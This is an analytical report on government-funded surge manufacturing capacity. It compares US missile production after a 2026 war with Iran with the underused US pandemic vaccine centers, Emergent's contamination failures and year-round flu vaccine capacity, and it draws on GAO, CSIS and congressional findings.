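By late August the reconciliation money looked doubtful. The administration had asked for $350 billion for defense through reconciliation, including $47 billion for munitions. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reported that the House and Senate budget resolutions allowed $60 billion for defense in total. The regular budget was also late, and both chambers had passed versions of a stopgap that would hold spending at the 2026 level into December. Under a stopgap, the Defense Department may not raise production rates unless Congress grants an exception.

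Such delays are normal, as the department has started 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap or a government shutdown. A company that expects steadily rising orders has to plan for the department often being unable to increase them on time.

A Senate bill would partly solve this. It would move the multiyear contracts into the regular budget and provide $40.6 billion for nine munitions, including PAC-3 MSE, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The nine also include GMLRS, which is missing from the council's list. The bill had not become law by mid-November. Even if it passes, Congress will have to find similar sums in later years.

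### What the war with Iran used up

The US-Israeli war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. In the 39 days before a ceasefire, US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and more than 1,100 JASSM air-launched cruise missiles. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that they used about half of the prewar stocks of Patriot interceptors, THAAD interceptors and Precision Strike Missiles, and about a third of the stocks of JASSMs, Tomahawks and the Navy's Standard Missiles. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reports a later estimate that the stock of Patriot interceptors had fallen by some 65 percent. Missile inventories are classified, so outsiders calculated these estimates from budget documents and news reports.

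The Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to refill its stocks in the Middle East. In July, President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, objected to calling munitions "depleted," according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*.

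In the spring, CSIS judged that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of the war with Iran, and that the danger lay in a second war, especially one with China. If the July report is right, that judgment was too optimistic about interceptors. By November 10, when Trump was considering whether to resume the war, a few inventories were "critically short" (Park 2026, *Munition Inventories*), although others were in good shape.

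### How long replacement takes

The May study by CSIS estimated when each stock would return to its prewar level.

| Munition | Average yearly US purchases over the past decade | Return to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 86 | Late 2030 |
| Patriot | 225 | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | – | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | – | Early 2029 |
| JASSM | Nearly 500 | Within about a year |

Analyses from later in the year do not show that the wait has shortened. In August CSIS put manufacturing lead times for the most advanced missiles at 25 to 51 months, and its *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* found that several critical munitions still needed more than three years. The dates in the table also depend partly on the 2027 orders, so a funding delay would push some of them back.

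Most of the wait for new missiles comes after the contract is signed. CSIS expected deliveries of the JASSM cruise missiles in the 2027 budget to take 53 months to complete: six from the start of the fiscal year to a signed contract, 36 more to the first delivery, and another 11 to the last. Multiyear contracts mainly shorten the six months before signing, because officials do not have to negotiate a new deal each year. These contracts can shorten production only if companies and suppliers use the promise of later orders to buy parts early and add machines.

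US forces fired roughly similar numbers of Tomahawks and JASSMs, but the Tomahawk stock needs more than four years to recover and the JASSM stock about a year at most. The Tomahawks fired equal nearly 12 years of average purchases, while the JASSMs equal just over two. In Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), Mark Cancian, who co-wrote the May study, explained the difference the same way, saying that the Pentagon had bought JASSMs steadily and the missiles that take longer to replace only in small numbers.

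This supports steady buying but is little evidence about surge. The JASSM line was already running at about its surge rate to fill old orders, and missiles from those orders will refill the stock, so Lockheed Martin did not have to speed up. If the war had used 3,000 JASSMs, the line would have had no obvious way to build replacements faster without new capacity.

### Missing suppliers

Many suppliers several tiers below the main contractors have disappeared over the past two decades, according to the podcast *The Record Budgets and Missing Suppliers Shaping America’s Munitions Ramp* (Andersen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026). Its participants also debated whether China could halt US munitions production through its control of critical minerals.

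The Pentagon is also making long-term agreements with suppliers. The Department of War's *DoW Secures 7-Year Agreements With General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin* describes one with General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, the company that ran the Mesquite plant. The agreement covers motor cases, seeker housings and other parts for PAC-3 MSE and THAAD, and guarantees minimum yearly quantities, subject to annual funding. L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, has pledged more than $1 billion to expand a site in Virginia. Under the PAC-3 MSE agreement, the department will also help key suppliers get seven-year subcontracts, according to *US DoW to Triple PAC-3 MSE Production* (2026).

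These agreements improve on 2022, when several missile programs turned to the same few motor makers at once, but they mostly reach large companies near the top of the supply chain. A motor maker with a seven-year order still needs propellant chemicals, and the small firm that makes one of them may lack both a long contract and the money to expand. Minerals are further from a solution, since efforts to build a rare earth supply outside China are at an early stage and the Pentagon's request for more than $48 billion for critical minerals is in the same uncertain reconciliation package.

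Investment has risen, which is some evidence that the promises have had an effect. Publicly traded companies with framework agreements reported 31 percent more capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That figure includes civilian businesses at Boeing, Honeywell and RTX (Raytheon's parent company), so it doesn't show how much investment in missiles rose. There is less evidence on output. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* that in September the Pentagon had still not released the plans for faster production that it had given companies 21 days to submit.

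### Another collapse in orders

The agreements could also repeat the old boom and bust on a larger scale. Before the war the United States bought an average of 225 Patriot interceptors a year. About half of current output goes to foreign customers. If US purchases fell back to 225 and foreign customers bought the same number, a plant built to make 2,000 a year would make about 450, less than a quarter of its capacity.

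A larger plant normally has a higher minimum sustaining rate, so if orders fell, the Pentagon would face the same choice the Army faced at Lima, with a bigger factory and more jobs at stake. The reimbursement terms protect Lockheed Martin's investors from a fall in orders, but they do not keep the line open. They also may not protect a small supplier that bought machines based on the company's forecast.

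Supporters of the agreements can fairly argue that demand will last for the next several years. Stocks will take until about 2030 to recover, and CSIS expects it to take several more years for them to reach the levels war planners want. Foreign demand is also strong. Other countries have ordered nearly 1,900 PAC-3 MSE interceptors since 2020, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have used up much of their THAAD stock. Sustaining production will be harder once those stocks are full, perhaps around the time the seven-year agreements end.

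Keeping the new plants after that need not be very expensive. If yearly upkeep is 5 percent of what Lockheed Martin invests, the same assumption as for the shell plants, it would come to $400 million to $450 million a year for more than 20 sites, or less than 1 percent of the 2027 missile request. That would preserve only the buildings and machines. Keeping skilled workers and suppliers would require orders, and the government would have to set the rate of those orders before purchases collapsed.

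Critics of the defense budget have the opposite worry, that orders will stay high because the factories exist. The Project On Government Oversight, a spending watchdog, argues in *Rebuilding Munitions Stockpiles Shouldn't Break the Bank* that Congress should not let the shortage become an excuse for a soaring defense budget. The history of the Lima tank plant suggests that this worry is reasonable too.

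### The case for cheaper weapons

In *Out of Ammo*, an August report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced missiles cannot solve the Pentagon's immediate problem. They think the risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan is high enough that the United States must be better prepared within two years. Long production times and shortages of materials and workers will prevent production of missiles such as the Tomahawk from scaling up by then. The report therefore recommends that the Pentagon buy what it calls "precise mass": drones, cheap cruise missiles and sensors that companies can make quickly and troops can treat as expendable. It accepts that advanced missiles remain useful alongside these.

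The Pentagon has requested more than 27,000 cheap air-launched cruise missiles over five years and plans to receive about 10,000 cheap ground-launched ones by the start of 2030. Anduril, a newer defense company, signed an agreement for one of the ground-launched types in May 2026 and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. By comparison, a Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. During the war the United States also used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from an Iranian design. It costs $55,000, has a range of 500 miles and took 18 months to develop.

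Cheap weapons could also make surge capacity easier to maintain, since the suppliers of their ordinary commercial parts do not need defense orders to stay in business. Designs may change so often that a large stockpile would soon be out of date, so a line that keeps making small batches of the latest model might be worth more.

Nobody yet knows how well many of the new cheap weapons work. The Pentagon has not disclosed a full assessment of LUCAS, and the cheap cruise missiles exist mostly as orders and plans. Ukraine has shown that a country can build drones on a huge scale within two years, but a war over Taiwan would be fought over much longer distances. Cheap interceptors can stop slow drones, but ballistic missiles are harder. The Missile Defense Agency wants an interceptor for them that costs less than $750,000 but does not have one.

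Doshi and colleagues also want the Pentagon to put speed ahead of cost and quality, within limits on time and scope. The Army took a similar risk at Mesquite and failed. The risk is more acceptable for cheap weapons than for a single large plant, because a failed drone order would cost less and the Pentagon could turn to other makers. Early batches should still be tested before the Pentagon orders tens of thousands. CSIS recommends buying both cheap and advanced weapons, which seems right because a cheap missile available in 2027 and an advanced one available in 2030 do not really meet the same need.

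### Britain's "always on" plan and the EU's reserved capacity

Britain and the European Union have made standing capacity a more explicit goal. The British government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for "always on" munitions production that could expand quickly. The government promised £6 billion for munitions during the current Parliament, including £1.5 billion for the "always on" program. The program included at least six new factories for munitions and energetics (explosives and propellants). The government also planned to buy up to 7,000 British-made long-range weapons.

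The British plan combines public investment in plants with orders to keep them busy. Its emphasis on energetics addresses a weakness the United States found when it tried to make more shells. But the review did not set peacetime and wartime production rates for each product, so it is hard to judge how much surge capacity the £1.5 billion is meant to buy. In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence named 13 possible sites and said it expected to start building the first factory in 2026. None of the six planned factories had been built by then.

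The EU started earlier, with grants. Its 2023 Act in Support of Ammunition Production provided €500 million to expand the output of shells, missiles and their ingredients. It also allowed grants for "reserved surge manufacturing capacities," meaning plant a company keeps available beyond its normal needs. In March 2024 the European Commission chose 31 projects, and about three quarters of the money went to explosives and powder, because short supplies of both were limiting shell production. The Commission expected the program to help raise European capacity to two million shells a year by the end of 2025.

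A broader successor, the European Defence Industry Programme, became law in December 2025 with €1.5 billion through the end of 2027. The Commission had said in its 2024 defense industry strategy that the program would support "ever-warm" facilities, which are similar to warm lines as the term is used here.

The EU grants are small. The whole €500 million ammunition program cost about as much as the US Army spent on Mesquite, and the grants cover only part of each project, with companies or national governments paying the rest. More importantly, the EU helps fund factories but leaves most of the buying to its member states, so a company can receive a grant for a powder plant and later get too few government orders to keep it open. The US agreements have the reverse weakness, since they promise orders but include little about what happens to the plant once the orders end.

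The 2024 grants mainly enlarged plants that already had more orders than they could fill, so they do not yet test the idea of reserved capacity. When demand falls, somebody will have to pay for the plants' upkeep each year, as the EU already does for some vaccine plants.

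## The US vaccine manufacturing centers: reserved plants that were little used before COVID-19

The US government paid for emergency vaccine plants and then gave them too little work. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hired three organizations to set up sites that could start making vaccine within weeks of a flu pandemic. It spent about $400 million on buildings, equipment and training, but only $33 million on orders placed with the sites before COVID-19. Neither of the two remaining sites was ready for large-scale production when HHS needed them in 2020, and one lost enough vaccine ingredient for 525 million doses.

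### How a vaccine reaches the public

The first stage of vaccine manufacture produces the drug substance, which is the active ingredient in bulk. For many vaccines, workers grow cells in a bioreactor (a tank or large plastic bag), use the cells to produce a virus or protein, and purify the result. In the second stage, filling and finishing, workers mix the drug substance with any other ingredients, fill sterile vials, and label and pack them. The two stages need different equipment and often happen at different companies.

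The company that invented a vaccine may not own enough plants to make it. Before another company can help, the inventor has to share what it knows about the product, the manufacturing process and the test methods, a step known as technology transfer. The new plant then has to show that it can make the same product.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plant as well as the vaccine. It checks that the plant follows current good manufacturing practices, which are minimum standards for buildings, methods and controls. To produce on a commercial scale, a plant must run its process many times and show that quality stays high at large volumes. The FDA can authorize a vaccine faster in an emergency, but it still decides whether a particular plant's output may be released to the public.

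Nobody can know in advance which vaccine a pandemic will require, so the staff of a reserved vaccine plant may have to learn a new product during the emergency. A missile line, by contrast, makes the same missile in peace and war. Between emergencies, vaccine plant staff mainly need practice in technology transfer and quality control, which they can get by making other products.

### What the 2012 contracts required

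In the 2009 flu pandemic, manufacturers made an effective vaccine, but it was not widely available until the virus had spread through the population. After a 2010 review, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created the Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. It put them under the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), its office for developing and buying products against health emergencies. The contractors were Emergent in Baltimore, Novartis in Holly Springs, North Carolina, and the Texas A&M University System in College Station. CSL later took over the Novartis site, which became CSL Seqirus.

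According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014), the contracts required each center to be able to make 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months of receiving the virus strain, with the first doses ready in 12 weeks. Each center also had to train workers and offer "core services" to companies developing defenses against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. For example, a center might make a small batch of a company's new vaccine for a clinical trial.

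The plants were to use flexible equipment, such as disposable bags that need no sterilizing between products. GAO called the planned surge capacity a "warm base," meaning a finished plant that could start quickly but did not have to be producing already. The phrase was therefore closer to the older meaning of a warm line than to low-rate production.

The contracts did include ways to keep the centers active. BARDA could extend the contracts every year until 2037. In each extension year, the centers had to make their core services available to HHS for six months, and HHS would pay for the unused readiness if it ordered less than that. BARDA also agreed to pay for keeping the flu capacity ready. Between pandemics, the centers could sell that capacity to other customers if they returned it on request.

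The government's initial awards for the centers came to about $400 million, and the contractors agreed to add up to $194 million. News accounts and summaries sometimes give the program's cost as nearly $440 million, which includes about $40 million for four other companies that formed a separate network able to fill and pack up to 117 million doses in 12 weeks. These figures exclude an earlier flu vaccine plant at Holly Springs, for which BARDA and Novartis signed a cost-sharing contract in 2009.

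### Plenty for buildings, little for products

The most complete record of later spending is GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Its figures cover 2012 through 2021.

| Site | Government spending on setup | Site's own share | Orders before COVID-19 | COVID-19 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | $136.7 million | $62.0 million | $32.1 million | $506.4 million |
| CSL Seqirus | $89.6 million | $30.9 million | None | None |
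| Texas A&M | $176.7 million | $112.0 million | $1.1 million | $272.4 million |
| Total | $403.0 million | $204.9 million | $33.2 million | $778.8 million |

Before the pandemic, the government spent about $12 on setting up the sites for every dollar it spent on orders. Emergent received five of the six orders. Four were for small batches of an Ebola vaccine, a Zika vaccine, antibodies for laboratory use and a treatment for hemorrhagic fevers, and all had ended by the end of 2017. The fifth, which began in 2018, paid for testing a stored adjuvant (a compound that strengthens the immune response to a vaccine) and extending its shelf life. Texas A&M's only order was for the technology transfer of an anthrax vaccine. CSL Seqirus never received an order and left the program by mutual agreement in 2018.

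In the same year a joint team from BARDA and the Defense Department reviewed the centers. Two were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent. The Defense Department had a similar plant in Florida that was using 38 percent, and the reviewers considered that one seriously underused too.

BARDA had expected other companies to provide much of the centers' work. But officials at two centers told GAO that potential customers feared losing their place when the government needed the plant. The centers also had no record of making FDA-approved products, so a customer risked delays. Many of the products the centers were built to make had little commercial market.

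That left the government as the main possible customer, but BARDA did not have the money. Its orders averaged about $4 million a year. Officials from BARDA and one center estimated that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. BARDA sought money for this, but HHS's budgets for fiscal years 2018 through 2020 did not include it.

The contracts' readiness payments made the shortage worse in one way, by giving BARDA a reason not to declare the centers ready. The payments were meant to keep the plants ready, and BARDA would owe a center a regular fee once it formally declared that the center could provide core services. BARDA officials told GAO that they avoided making the declaration because they could not pay the fee, even though this hurt their relationship with the sites.

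### What the sites did not learn

BARDA distinguishes capacity (buildings and equipment) from capability (skilled workers, materials and quality systems). The 2012 program had bought mostly capacity. Without regular work, the centers could not hire enough experienced people or spend enough time testing their equipment. One center said it had been unable to fully staff its plant because it lacked steady funding.

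Small orders did not solve this. BARDA officials told GAO that experience with clinical trial batches did not necessarily carry over to commercial production. A plant that makes one small batch at a time can store materials in a corridor and remove waste slowly. At full volume, it needs much more storage, faster waste removal and more staff who know the procedures. Low-rate production may therefore keep a vaccine plant ready only for small batches, unless staff regularly practice at closer to emergency scale.

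BARDA also found it hard to assess a center that was not making anything, so its audits and visits were more limited when there were no orders. Two centers said they had proposed projects and customers but could not get clear guidance or agreement from BARDA. High turnover among BARDA's contracting officers added to the confusion.

Emergent also had less time to prepare than the 2012 start date suggests. Its deadline for finishing construction and proving its flu vaccine capacity to the FDA was June 2020, three months after the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19.

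### Reserving the plants in 2020

In mid-2020 BARDA reserved both remaining centers for COVID-19 vaccines. It did not seek competing bids, because it wanted to secure the space before private companies could "capture" it, according to Pink Sheet's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*. The two awards were worth nearly $900 million, including money for new equipment. GAO's total is lower, at $779 million, because it covers only payments made.

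Emergent's share was initially $628 million, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memo by the Democratic staff of two House committees. About $542 million of the contract was a reservation fee of $27 million a month, which also covered two filling plants. Emergent deducted the fee from the price of any vaccine batches it made in the reserved space. The government still paid the fee when the space stood empty, and could not carry the unused time forward. On an earnings call, Emergent's chief financial officer said that reserving the space involved minimal cost, and named the fees as a main reason for the company's higher profit margins.

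The Texas A&M terms appear in BARDA's *CIADM Manufacturing Capacity Reservation and Expansion*, an order that ran from July 2020 to December 2021. Fujifilm Diosynth Biotechnologies, which operated the plant, already had commercial customers. It could keep two of them, but had to delay or cancel work for the others or move it to another building. It could not sign contracts for new work in the reserved plant, and BARDA chose which vaccine developers could use the space. Fujifilm also had to hire and train 100 more people. As at Baltimore, the monthly fee was due regardless of how many batches the plant made, and it counted toward the price of those batches.

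Customers who had worried about losing their place at a center were right, at least at Texas A&M. A basic difficulty with filling a reserved plant with commercial work is that the more useful the work is for keeping staff in practice, the more customers the government has to displace in an emergency. The government handled this fairly sensibly in the Texas A&M order by keeping two customers in place and paying for new equipment in the building where some of the others were moved.

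The order also provided that, after the pandemic, Fujifilm would own the new equipment and pay to maintain it for the rest of its useful life. In return, the government could claim priority use if it gave reasonable notice and paid a reasonable fee. This arrangement moves the holding cost to a company that can earn money from the equipment, and it works as long as the company has enough customers.

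### Contamination in Baltimore

Emergent agreed to make drug substance for Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. Both vaccines use a modified virus to carry genetic instructions into the body's cells.

The government knew that the plant had problems. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes a BARDA audit and an FDA inspection in April 2020, before the award. The auditors found "substantial evidence" that Bayview was not following good manufacturing practices, and the inspectors found poorly trained employees and weak protection against contamination. In June a federal adviser reported that much of the large equipment was unsuitable for the new vaccines, that Emergent's staffing plans seemed inadequate, and that the plant had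 concentrated on research and development for more than eight years. Both vaccine companies found faults in their own audits but accepted Emergent's plans to correct them.

Emergent started its first commercial batches of the AstraZeneca vaccine in late July, before it had corrected all the faults. In October and November it lost seven batches to microbes, partly because of poor cleaning. In December contamination and an equipment failure ruined enough ingredient for about 30 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

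In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson tested a batch of its vaccine ingredient and found that it contained the virus used in AstraZeneca's vaccine. Emergent's chief executive, Robert Kramer, later told Congress that material leaving the AstraZeneca area had probably passed near a nutrient solution that workers were preparing for a Johnson & Johnson run. He said the company did not know exactly how the virus got into the solution, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Key takeaways from Emergent's trip to The Hill*.

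FDA inspectors found several possible routes for contamination. Security cameras had recorded workers carrying unsealed bags of waste from one vaccine area through the warehouse, where raw materials for the other vaccine were held. Staff who entered both areas on the same day were supposed to record that they had showered. Over about a month, one worker entered both areas on 19 days but recorded only one shower.

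The government ended AstraZeneca production at Bayview in April 2021 and paused work on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Emergent resumed that work in August. HHS ended the contract by agreement in November to avoid a long legal dispute. It did not ask for its money back because the FDA had released some of the plant's output.

The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported in August 2022 that everything made after the restart was also unusable (*Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions*).

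| When Emergent made the ingredient | What happened to it | Doses' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2021 pause | FDA released it | 180 million |
| Before the pause | Emergent or its customers stopped or rejected the batches | 240 million |
| Before the pause | It expired in quarantine | 60 million |
| After the restart | Emergent or Johnson & Johnson stopped or rejected the batches | 90 million |
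| After the restart | Johnson & Johnson judged it unusable after a batch failed inspection | 135 million |

The total loss was 525 million doses out of about 705 million, or roughly three quarters. Good Morning America pointed out in May 2022 that these were amounts of bulk ingredient, not finished vials. The totals are approximate because the number of doses in a batch varies.

The 180 million doses released from the plant came from about nine months of production, or 20 million a month. That is faster than the 2012 contract required, which was 50 million doses in four months, or 12.5 million a month. However, the contract was for a different kind of vaccine, and the doses were released only after long delays for testing. The plant also lost most of what it made, so nobody could have planned a vaccination campaign around it.

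The cost to the government is less certain. HHS told the committees that Emergent had received $330 million under the contract. GAO, citing BARDA, later put payments for the company's COVID-19 order at $506 million. GAO does not explain the difference, though its figure may include money paid after the contract ended.

### How much did low use explain?

BARDA officials blamed much of the trouble on how little the centers had been used. They told GAO that the centers had to create quality systems before they could begin production, whereas a plant that regularly made commercial products would already have had tested ones. Emergent hired quickly, and most of the new staff it reported to HHS in summer 2020 were temporary workers with little or no pharmaceutical experience.

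Emergent gave a similar explanation. In its response to the FDA's inspection, Emergent (2021) wrote that the rapid increase in production had caused "a dramatic increase in storage and staging demands" and much more waste. The plant was working at full capacity for the first time. It had also started both products at full scale immediately because vaccine was urgently needed. According to The Washington Times (2021), Kramer told Congress that making two new vaccines on that scale in one plant was unprecedented, and that the government had decided to do it.

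Making both vaccines in one plant was risky, but it directly explains only a small part of the loss. Emergent said its tests found the other vaccine's virus in only one batch, equivalent to about 15 million doses, or 3 percent of the total. The resulting pause probably contributed to the expiry of 60 million doses. Most of the other losses came from microbes, equipment failures and other faults that could have occurred in a plant making a single vaccine. Emergent also lost everything it made after AstraZeneca production ended, when only one vaccine remained in the plant.

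Low use before COVID-19 explains the plant's problems in the first months better than its later ones. By August 2021 the staff had about nine months of experience with large-scale production, followed by a pause for repairs and training with help from Johnson & Johnson and outside experts. Yet in early 2022, inspectors from the European Union, Canada and South Africa found that the plant still did not meet their standards.

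Some of the failures had little to do with experience at scale. In June 2020 the executive in charge of manufacturing told a colleague that he had been warning senior management about weak quality systems "for a few years." A plant with few orders has time to repair its quality systems, even if it lacks the money. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed tags that marked two containers as having a possible quality problem, then put them back that evening. A consultant to Emergent concluded that they did this to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention. A Johnson & Johnson representative later told the committees that it signaled "a shift from capability to misconduct."

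Government oversight also failed. BARDA went ahead after its own auditors had found serious faults, and Emergent received its monthly fee under the contract whether or not it produced usable vaccine. HHS began withholding payments only after the cross-contamination. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, told committee staff that his agency had wrongly assumed Emergent's experience would be enough. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official responsible for preparedness at the time, said nobody had told him about the early findings.

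Texas A&M's center is a rough comparison for Bayview. It had received even less government work before the pandemic, and BARDA found faults there too, including inconsistent records. But GAO reports no comparable losses at the Texas plant, which made ingredients for two vaccine candidates. The two cases differ in other ways, since Fujifilm already had commercial customers and was using different technology. Still, the comparison suggests that low use made both centers slow and unreliable, and that poor management made the failure at Bayview much larger.

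### What readiness would have cost

BARDA estimated that keeping each facility ready would cost $30 million to $60 million a year. At that rate, keeping Emergent and Texas A&M ready from 2015 through 2019 would have cost $300 million to $600 million. According to GAO, the government paid them $779 million during the pandemic. Steady funding would not have avoided all of that spending, because much of it was advance payment for batches. But keeping one site ready for a year would have cost about as much as one or two months of Emergent's reservation fee.

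Keeping all three centers ready would have cost $90 million to $180 million a year. If the yearly chance of a serious pandemic is 4 percent, or one every 25 years on average, the centers would have to prevent $2.3 billion to $4.5 billion in losses per pandemic to pass the insurance test. Vaccinating people even a few weeks sooner could easily be worth that much in a pandemic as severe as COVID-19.

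The benefit depends, however, on whether the plants can make the vaccine that works. The first two COVID-19 vaccines distributed in the United States, in December 2020, used messenger RNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. Neither center made them. A representative of one center told GAO that plants cannot switch quickly between technologies, and suggested that BARDA fund spare capacity for a few technologies. That would raise the holding cost, since the government would be paying for some plants it would not use in the next pandemic.

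### The BioMaP-Consortium

HHS announced the end of the program in 2022 and set up a successor, the Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Preparedness Consortium (BioMaP-Consortium), in September 2023. Its member companies make raw materials, drug ingredients and manufacturing equipment, or fill vials. Only members can compete for its awards, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Advanced Technology International manages the consortium for BARDA under a ten-year arrangement.

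The main idea is to use plants that already have commercial work. Large manufacturers would keep their staff in practice at their own expense, so BARDA would need to pay less to keep them ready. To attract these companies, BARDA uses "other transaction agreements," which are exempt from many federal purchasing rules on accounting and intellectual property. BARDA's stated goal in 2022 was for US industry to be able to make enough vaccine for the country within 130 days of identifying a threat, and for the world within 200 days.

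This could solve the problem of idle staff, but companies still have reason to fear that the government will take over their capacity. The consortium also began without a dedicated budget, and officials at one of the old centers told GAO that without regular orders the consortium would be an "on-paper" exercise. The flexible contracts also require experienced managers, and in April 2022 BARDA had only half the contracting staff it needed.

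GAO therefore recommended that BARDA systematically record the program's risks, the resources needed to address them and the program's progress, and share this record with senior officials and Congress. In September 2025 HHS supplied a document on how BARDA manages risk, and in May 2026 BARDA showed that the consortium's office was using a tool to track and reduce risks. GAO then considered the recommendation met. This is evidence that BARDA now has a procedure for tracking problems such as unstable funding, but not that it has solved them.

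So far the consortium's announced awards have gone mostly to ingredients for ordinary medicines. Antheia and Capra Biosciences received the first awards in July 2024, worth $11 million and $7.5 million, according to ATI (2024), the firm that manages the consortium. The API Innovation Center has received more than $22 million since September 2024, initially for ingredients in drugs for asthma, high blood pressure and anxiety, according to a March report by BARDA's parent agency (ASPR, 2026). Manus won $15 million in February 2026, after an earlier award for a malaria drug ingredient (ASPR, 2026). These awards total about $55 million, not counting Manus's earlier one.

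BARDA's 2026 calls for proposals have a similar emphasis. *Production of Drug Substances and Drug Products at Commercial Scale* (2026) concerns antimicrobial drugs and large-volume injected fluids, and *Ensuring American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience through Vendor Managed Inventory (VMI) Capabilities* (2026) seeks suppliers to hold stocks of drug ingredients. Such projects may well prevent shortages, but none of them reserves a plant for making pandemic vaccine, which some European governments now do for a yearly fee.

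Two projects are closer to the old centers' purpose. CHO Plus (2025) is developing cell lines that could produce more antibodies against filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola. In 2025 BARDA also sought US contract manufacturers to take over foreign production of vaccine candidates against Marburg virus and the Sudan type of Ebola, according to EverGlade's *BARDA’s Onshoring of Viral Hemorrhagic Fevers Vaccine Candidates*. The companies would complete the technology transfer before an outbreak, when they have time to find mistakes. Afterward, their staff would still need to make occasional batches to stay in practice.

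## Pandemic flu vaccine: capacity kept in use by the yearly flu season

Flu vaccine makers have the steady work that the US centers lacked, because flu viruses keep changing and people need a new vaccine every year. A plant that makes seasonal vaccine can switch to a pandemic strain with the same staff, equipment and process. Seasonal sales cover most of its fixed costs, so the government has to pay only for what seasonal production does not require, such as eggs outside the usual production months, extra capacity or a stock of bird flu vaccine.

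The 2009 flu pandemic tested this design. The US government bought more than 190 million doses from established flu vaccine makers, but fewer than 17 million had shipped by the end of October, when cases peaked.

### Eggs all year round

The traditional way to make flu vaccine is to inject the virus into fertilized chicken eggs, let it multiply, and then harvest it. Farms used to supply these eggs only in the months when companies made seasonal vaccine, although a pandemic could start at any time. The eggs do not keep for long, so the only way to maintain a reserve is to keep hens laying all year.

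In November 2004 HHS gave Aventis Pasteur, later Sanofi Pasteur, a base contract of nearly $10 million to move toward a year-round egg supply. HHS said the plan added backup suppliers and spare flocks in case disease, a natural disaster or terrorism affected the main ones. Disease is a particular risk for egg-based production because a bird flu that threatened people might kill the hens first.

According to HHS's *BARDA Funds Year-Round Egg Supply for Pandemic Flu Vaccine* (2010), the contract supplied eggs during the 2009 pandemic in a season when they are normally scarce. It provided twice as many as the government's bird flu stockpile needed, and the surplus allowed Sanofi to open a second US production line. The government renewed the contract in 2010 for $57 million over three years, with enough eggs for a third line in a pandemic. According to ASPR, the government was still paying Sanofi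 to keep a continuous supply in October 2024.

### Holly Springs

A newer method grows the virus in mammalian cells, which a company can freeze and store in advance. In January 2009 HHS awarded Novartis a $487 million contract to help build the first large US plant of this kind, in Holly Springs, North Carolina. *Novartis gets US contract for cell-based flu vaccine plant* (2009), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports that HHS would pay 40 percent of the plant's cost and Novartis 60 percent. About $317 million of the contract was for construction and $170 million for vaccine. If the $317 million covered HHS's 40 percent, the plant would cost about $790 million, although The Nation's Health later put the figure at nearly $1 billion.

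In return, Novartis promised the capacity to make 150 million doses within six months of a pandemic declaration. It also had to supply two commercial-scale lots a year for at least three years, and the government could keep buying vaccine for another 17 years. At the opening in 2011, HHS said the partnership would stay under contract for at least 25 years, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *HHS* (2011).

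Spread over 25 years, ignoring interest, the $487 million comes to about $19 million a year. That is less than the $30 million to $60 million a year that BARDA estimated for keeping one of the later centers ready, which doesn't include construction. If we again assume a 4 percent yearly chance of a serious pandemic, Holly Springs has to prevent about $490 million in losses per pandemic to pass the insurance test. These figures leave out an earlier $220 million contract to develop Novartis's cell-based vaccines, which would raise the yearly cost to about $28 million.

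The plant took years to build up its seasonal production. It was planned to make 50 million doses a year, according to CIDRAP's *Novartis unveils US cell-based flu vaccine plant*, but was making only 5 million when Seqirus bought it in 2015. Output reached about 20 million two years later, and Seqirus (2017) said this capacity was enough for 150 million pandemic doses in six months.

The arithmetic behind that conversion roughly works. Each seasonal dose contained antigen (the ingredient that provokes an immune response) for four strains, and a pandemic dose needs antigen for only one. Twenty million seasonal doses therefore contain as much antigen as 80 million single-strain doses of the same strength. Seqirus also planned to use an adjuvant, which can reduce the antigen needed per dose and could account for the rest of the increase.

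By the same ratio, the 5 million three-strain doses of 2015 correspond to fewer than 30 million pandemic doses, though the plant may have been able to make more than it sold. CIDRAP's *FDA OKs Novartis's US cell-based flu vaccine facility* reported that the plant was already certified "pandemic ready" while Novartis owned it, but several seasons of rising output are better evidence of surge capacity than that certification.

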